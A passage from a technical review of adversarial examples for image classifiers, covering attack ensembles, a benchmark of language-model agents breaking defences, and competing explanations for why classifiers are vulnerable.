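where $Q$ is the share of images that the set breaks and $\oplus$ adds an attack to it. If one attack would break a further 30% of images in 50 steps and another 20% in 20 steps, AutoAE adds the second, because it breaks more images per step.

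A new attack adds only the images that the attacks already in the set failed to break, so any given attack adds less as the set grows. Liu and colleagues used this property to prove that the chosen set breaks at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the number of images that the best possible set breaks with the same total number of steps. The proof covers only the available attacks and the model used to choose them. The guarantee is no help if every available attack fails on a defence with masked gradients, because the best possible set then fails too.

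They built two sets of attacks, one for $L_\infty$ budgets and one for Euclidean budgets, using a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model for each, and applied them unchanged to 45 leading defences on RobustBench. In 44 cases the results were at least as strong as those of existing ensembles, and in 29 they were stronger than the best evaluation known at the time. AutoAE produces a better standard test, but it does not answer Tramèr and colleagues' objection, because the attacks stay the same for every new defence.

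### Language models as attackers

A language model that can read a defence's code and write its own attack can go beyond a fixed library of parts. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can break defences against adversarial examples without human help. Carlini and Tramèr, who had both worked on the study of thirteen defences, helped build the benchmark. Some of its defences were written as exercises, and others came from real research code.

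Carlini and colleagues' agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With a stronger language model, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences, so success on simplified code was a poor predictor of success on real defences. They attribute the lower success rate on real defences to the greater difficulty of working with real code.

These scores are from March 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest, since language models have become much better at long programming tasks. Even then, the 21% score was evidence against the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated at all, because the agents broke some published defences on their own.

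## What the failures say about why classifiers are vulnerable

A successful attack shows that a network has adversarial examples, but not why. Researchers have blamed the spacing of classes in feature space, the patterns that networks learn from their training data, a failure to respond to changes that matter, and a shortage of training images. These explanations predict different limits on what a pairing loss can achieve, so the record of such defences partly tests each one.

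### Classes that lie too close together

Mustafa and colleagues designed their class-separation loss on the premise that networks place different classes too close together in feature space. Ordinary training produces tight, evenly spaced clusters, an arrangement called neural collapse. Su and colleagues note that the paper that first described it also claimed that it helps against attacks.

Wide spacing between classes in feature space helps only if an attack cannot move an image's features equally far. A loss that pushes the clean classes apart may also increase how far an attack can move those features.

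A small invented dataset illustrates the problem. Each image consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and has the label $+1$ or $-1$. The number $a$ equals the label for 90% of images and its opposite for the rest, while $b$ is always 0.02 times the label. An attacker can change each number by up to 0.03. A network whose only feature is $h = 100b$ maps every clean image to 2 or −2, so all images in a class have the same feature value and the network makes no mistakes. But the attacker can lower $b$ from 0.02 to −0.01, which moves the feature from 2 to −1 and changes the answer. Using $h = 1{,}000b$ makes the gap between the classes ten times as wide, but the attack then moves the feature ten times as far. A network that used $a$ instead would have only 90% accuracy on clean images, but the attack would not reduce it.

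The attacks on neural collapse showed that real networks behave similarly. Su and colleagues also looked for where the attack takes effect inside ordinarily trained networks. In the early layers, the features of attacked images clustered about as tightly as those of clean images. A simple classifier that picked the nearest class centre in an early layer got about 40% of the attacked images right, while the full network got almost none. However, the attack had targeted the full network, and one aimed at the early layer might fool the simple classifier much more often. In the later layers, the clean images clustered more tightly, but the attacked images stopped clustering by their true class. The processing that tightens the clusters may therefore also amplify small disturbances.

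The premise could still be partly right, since an attack must cross the space between classes. But the networks trained only to separate classes lost nearly all their accuracy under attack, which refutes the stronger claim that wide spacing on clean images is enough for robustness.

### Features that predict well but change easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people cannot see and that small changes can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is *useful* if the first of these averages is positive, and *robustly useful* if the second is positive too:

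$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' \in S(x)} y\,f(x')\Big].$$

In the invented dataset, $b$ (divided by 0.02) scores 1 on clean images and −0.5 under attack, so it is useful but non-robust. $a$ scores 0.8 on clean images and 0.77 under attack. Ordinary training uses only clean images, so it favours $b$, which scores higher on them.

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For each training image, they chose a new class, used PGD with a small Euclidean budget to make an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. They chose the new class at random in one version and used the next class in a fixed order in another. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.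 The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels moved to the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% is stronger evidence than the 63.3%, even though it is lower. With random labels, the perturbation may add a little visible evidence for the new class, and a follow-up study that Ilyas and colleagues cite obtained a small amount of accuracy from this alone. When the labels move in a fixed order, whatever people can see in a training image consistently points to the wrong class. A network that relied on it would do worse than chance on the test set, so the network must have learned from information in the perturbations that also holds for ordinary photographs.

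In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues replaced each CIFAR-10 training image with an altered version of an unrelated image. They altered the unrelated image until its features in an adversarially trained network matched those of the original. Ordinary training on the altered images gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.9% under attack at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, compared with 0.0% under attack for ordinary training on the original images. Adversarial training reached 70.9% at the same budget, so changing the data gave only part of the robustness. But because only the data changed, this gain is hard to explain if the vulnerability comes entirely from the training method.

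### Whether pairing removes these features or hides them

A pairing loss can do either, depending on its inner attack. In the invented dataset, an attack can shift $b$ by one and a half times its clean value but can shift $a$ by only 3%. If the inner attack finds the worst perturbation, the pairing loss penalises reliance on $b$ and pushes the network towards $a$. But the network could pass $b$ through a function that is flat almost everywhere, such as $\tanh(10{,}000\,b)$. At $b = 0.02$, the computed value is exactly 1 and the gradient is zero, so an inner attack that starts very close to the clean image does not move and the pairing loss remains near zero. The decision still changes as soon as $b$ becomes negative.

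Transferred attacks are one way to tell the two outcomes apart. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set with labels moved to the next class. The better an architecture did on the normal test set, the more often adversarial images made for another network fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. They concluded that attacks transfer because networks learn similar non-robust features. Fu and colleagues found that images made for an ordinary network reduced a heavily smoothed network's accuracy to 8.2%. On that reading, smoothing had hidden these features, but the network still used them.

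Clean accuracy is a rougher guide to whether a defence has failed. A network that stops using useful features should make more mistakes on clean images, and the TRADES network has a clean accuracy of only 84.9% on CIFAR-10. The network with fixed class centres had a clean accuracy of 93.5%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.00%. But high clean accuracy does not prove that a defence has failed, since the most robust model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

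A more direct test would repeat the second experiment with a network trained by pairing instead of the adversarially trained one. Ordinary training on the matched images should produce some robustness if the paired network's features hold mainly robust information, and almost none if pairing only hid the non-robust features.

Even with a perfect inner attack, training might not remove such features cleanly. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small details that people also use to recognise things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A penalty strong enough to suppress the response to a slightly altered whisker may also weaken the response to real whiskers.

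### Disputes over the feature account

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and they cite a way to construct examples from which a network cannot learn anything that works on normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases *adversarial bugs*, blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that useful features should also be enough for learning good general-purpose representations.

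Two recent papers look for the cause in how networks store information. In *superposition*, a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. Suppose a network detects a cat by measuring activity along one direction, and 100 other concepts each overlap with that direction by 0.1. Increasing each of them by 0.1 raises the cat signal by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$, although nothing about cats has changed in the image.

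Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that superposition was enough to create vulnerability in synthetic settings, and that successful attacks on image classifiers had the structure this mechanism predicts. They present superposition as a complement to explanations based on data. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that it may be the primary cause. In toy models, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In a ResNet-18, they showed only that adversarial training changes superposition, not that changing superposition changes robustness, so the case for superposition as the cause is weaker in real networks.

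If classifiers are vulnerable because the many finer concepts they use to recognise each class overlap, class-separation losses addressed the wrong level of detail. Ten class centres fit easily into a layer with hundreds of dimensions, and moving them apart need not reduce that overlap.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Adversarial examples normally work because the classifier responds too strongly to irrelevant changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argue in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that classifiers are also too invariant, meaning they fail to respond to changes that alter the true class.

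They demonstrated this with a network that discards no information and so can run backwards. Its output contains as many numbers as the image. Some of them, $z_s$, are the logits, and the rest, $z_n$, play no part in the decision. Jacobsen and colleagues took $z_s$ from one image and $z_n$ from another, then ran the network in reverse:

$$x^* = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n).$$

The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. On ImageNet, pictures of different things could therefore receive identical probabilities for all 1,000 classes. The network was otherwise a normal classifier, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18. Feature adversaries with no limit on the perturbation produced nearly the same effect in a standard ResNet-152.

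Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to cross-entropy, which does not train a network to use more evidence than it needs to classify the training data. In one test, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position indicated the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training images, but its error rate was 73.8% on test digits without the pixel. Their invertible network had an error rate of 57.1% on the same test digits, which fell to 34.7% when they added a loss that discouraged class information in $z_n$.

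The argument applies directly to pairing. Many defences try to keep the logits nearly constant for every pair of images within the perturbation budget. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that a classifier that always gives the same answer achieves this perfectly. The classification loss rules out that extreme, but milder forms of excessive invariance can remain.

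*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on MNIST with 40 human judges. For each digit, a program searched for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then altered the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. An attempt succeeded if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 21% of the digits at a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range and on 37% at 0.4. One of the researchers, altering digits by hand at 0.4, succeeded on 88%. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is therefore large enough to change how people label some digits.

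The next test used a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. Its answers on the 100 automatically altered digits matched the original labels 96% of the time but the judges' labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with the judges 12% of the time. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the answer would stay the same even when the digit became a different one.

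Adversarial training made this kind of error more common. On digits that the judges had relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network matched the new labels 33% of the time, and a network trained at that budget never matched them. There were few such digits, but networks trained at larger budgets also matched the judges' labels less often. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

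In a pairing defence, a large perturbation budget and a heavy penalty carry different risks. If the budget is large enough to change an image's true class, a stronger penalty pushes the network harder to give similar logits to images from different classes. The usual budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 mostly avoids this, but Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Kannan and colleagues claimed robustness for ALP at the same budget. Even at a smaller budget, a heavy penalty can make a network worse at telling classes apart, as in the two-sided feature pairing that Waseda and colleagues tested.

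The released ALP model and the networks with fixed class centres were still too sensitive, since attacks changed their predictions on images whose true class had stayed the same. Excessive invariance therefore doesn't explain why they collapsed, but it does limit how strong a working pairing defence should be.

### How much of image space each class occupies

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, connect the two kinds of failure. For each class, they consider all possible images to which a network gives a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed the threshold. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples spread over, using

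$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the samples' principal directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, $d$ was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Most of the sampled images looked like noise to people, which is an extreme case of invariance. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this invariance also causes the sensitivity, because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have a lower $d$, down to about 250.

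This is a correlation, and part of it may come from how the measure treats confidence. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, so a threshold of 0.9 is stricter for them than for ordinary networks. Rescaling the logits would also change which images pass the threshold without changing any predicted class. One network with 43.2% robust accuracy had values of $d$ between about 1,400 and 3,000, so a network can be moderately robust without a small $d$.

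Salvatore and colleagues looked for invariance across the whole of image space, while the MNIST study looked at small changes near real digits. This difference may explain why the MNIST study found more robust networks to be more invariant, which appears to conflict with Salvatore and colleagues' result. Tramèr and colleagues make a similar distinction when they cite earlier work in which robust networks rarely gave the same logits to images of different classes. A pairing defence could therefore reduce one kind of invariance and increase the other.

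### Robustness that does not carry over to new images

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) offer the statistical explanation that a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy is too small for robust accuracy. They prove this for two classes of random points in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$ and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about $d^{1/4}$.

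The reason is easiest to see for a linear classifier that uses the average of $n$ training points, each multiplied by its label, as its weights. Leaving out constants:

- On a clean point, the score for the correct class is about $d$. With suitable constants, even $n = 1$ gives 99% accuracy.
- Each weight contains an error of about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by $\epsilon$ can exploit all $d$ errors at once and lower the score by about $\epsilon\, d^{5/4}/\sqrt n$.
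- This loss is smaller than $d$ only if $n$ is greater than about $\epsilon^2 \sqrt d$.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning method can do much better on this problem, whatever kind of classifier it produces. For a fixed budget, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly with $\sqrt d$. Their CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that something similar happens with photographs. An adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all its training images under attack, but only 47% of test images.

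Longer training can widen the gap. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that error on attacked test images was lowest soon after the learning rate was first reduced, then rose while error on attacked training images kept falling. They call this *robust overfitting*. The table gives the error on test images under PGD.

| Training | Budget | Lowest error | Error at the end |
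|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 8/255 | 44.1% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The pairing term in TRADES therefore did not prevent overfitting. Rice and colleagues also found that plain adversarial training matched TRADES under PGD when stopped at the right time, which is further reason to attribute part of the reported advantage of TRADES to when training stopped. They chose the stopping point using the test images, so the lowest errors are slightly optimistic.

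Poor generalisation does not explain why some defences collapsed, because their measured robustness fell on the same test images when the attack improved. It better explains why the surviving pairing defences levelled off near 50% on CIFAR-10, and why millions of generated images helped much more than a better pairing loss did. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, give theoretical support for using unlabelled images, which the pairing term in TRADES allows. They split the expected error under attack into a part for accuracy, which needs labels, and a part for stability, which does not. In their analysis, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning when enough unlabelled data is available.

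Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for simple data models, extra data can increase the difference in clean test error between robust and ordinary classifiers, at least up to a point. Both classifiers can still improve while this difference grows.

Recent work still treats robust overfitting as unsolved. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly fix. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that robust overfitting is worse at larger perturbation budgets and fairly mild at 2/255.

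### How the explanations fit together

Several of these explanations are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues think their own account explains why robust training needs more data. Robust training discards the non-robust features, which leaves less usable information in each image, so the network needs more images. They see a sharper conflict with the idea that adversarial examples come from ordinary overfitting, because a network trained on their relabelled images learned patterns that held for new photographs.

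The number of pixels may matter too. Some theorems show that, for certain kinds of high-dimensional data, every decision boundary must pass close to most images. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this cannot be the full explanation, since researchers have trained reasonably robust networks on standard datasets. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) varied image resolution in specially designed datasets. In one of them, the mean squared change needed for an untargeted attack was about 15 times smaller at a resolution of 400 than at 64. This is consistent with ALP keeping some robustness on small images and losing it on ImageNet, but the small-image datasets and ImageNet also differed in their classes. The paper leaves open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks themselves.

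### What a broken defence shows

A successful attack refutes a specific claim, such as that a particular network is robust at a given budget, or that a low value of a given penalty is enough to make networks robust. The idea behind the defence could still be right. For example, class spacing might matter even though the networks with fixed centres failed, because they may have failed due to a different weakness.

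The collapses also give little evidence for one explanation over another, because a network that relies on non-robust features, one with heavy superposition and one whose classes fill image space would all lose their accuracy under a good attack. Experiments that change one suspected cause at a time are more informative. For example, an experiment could replace the training images but keep the training method the same.

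Repeated failures also don't show that every accurate classifier must be vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple dataset on which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile boundary, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In the model that Schmidt and colleagues studied, a classifier with just enough data for ordinary accuracy must be vulnerable at moderate perturbation budgets, but the same simple averaging method becomes robust with enough examples.
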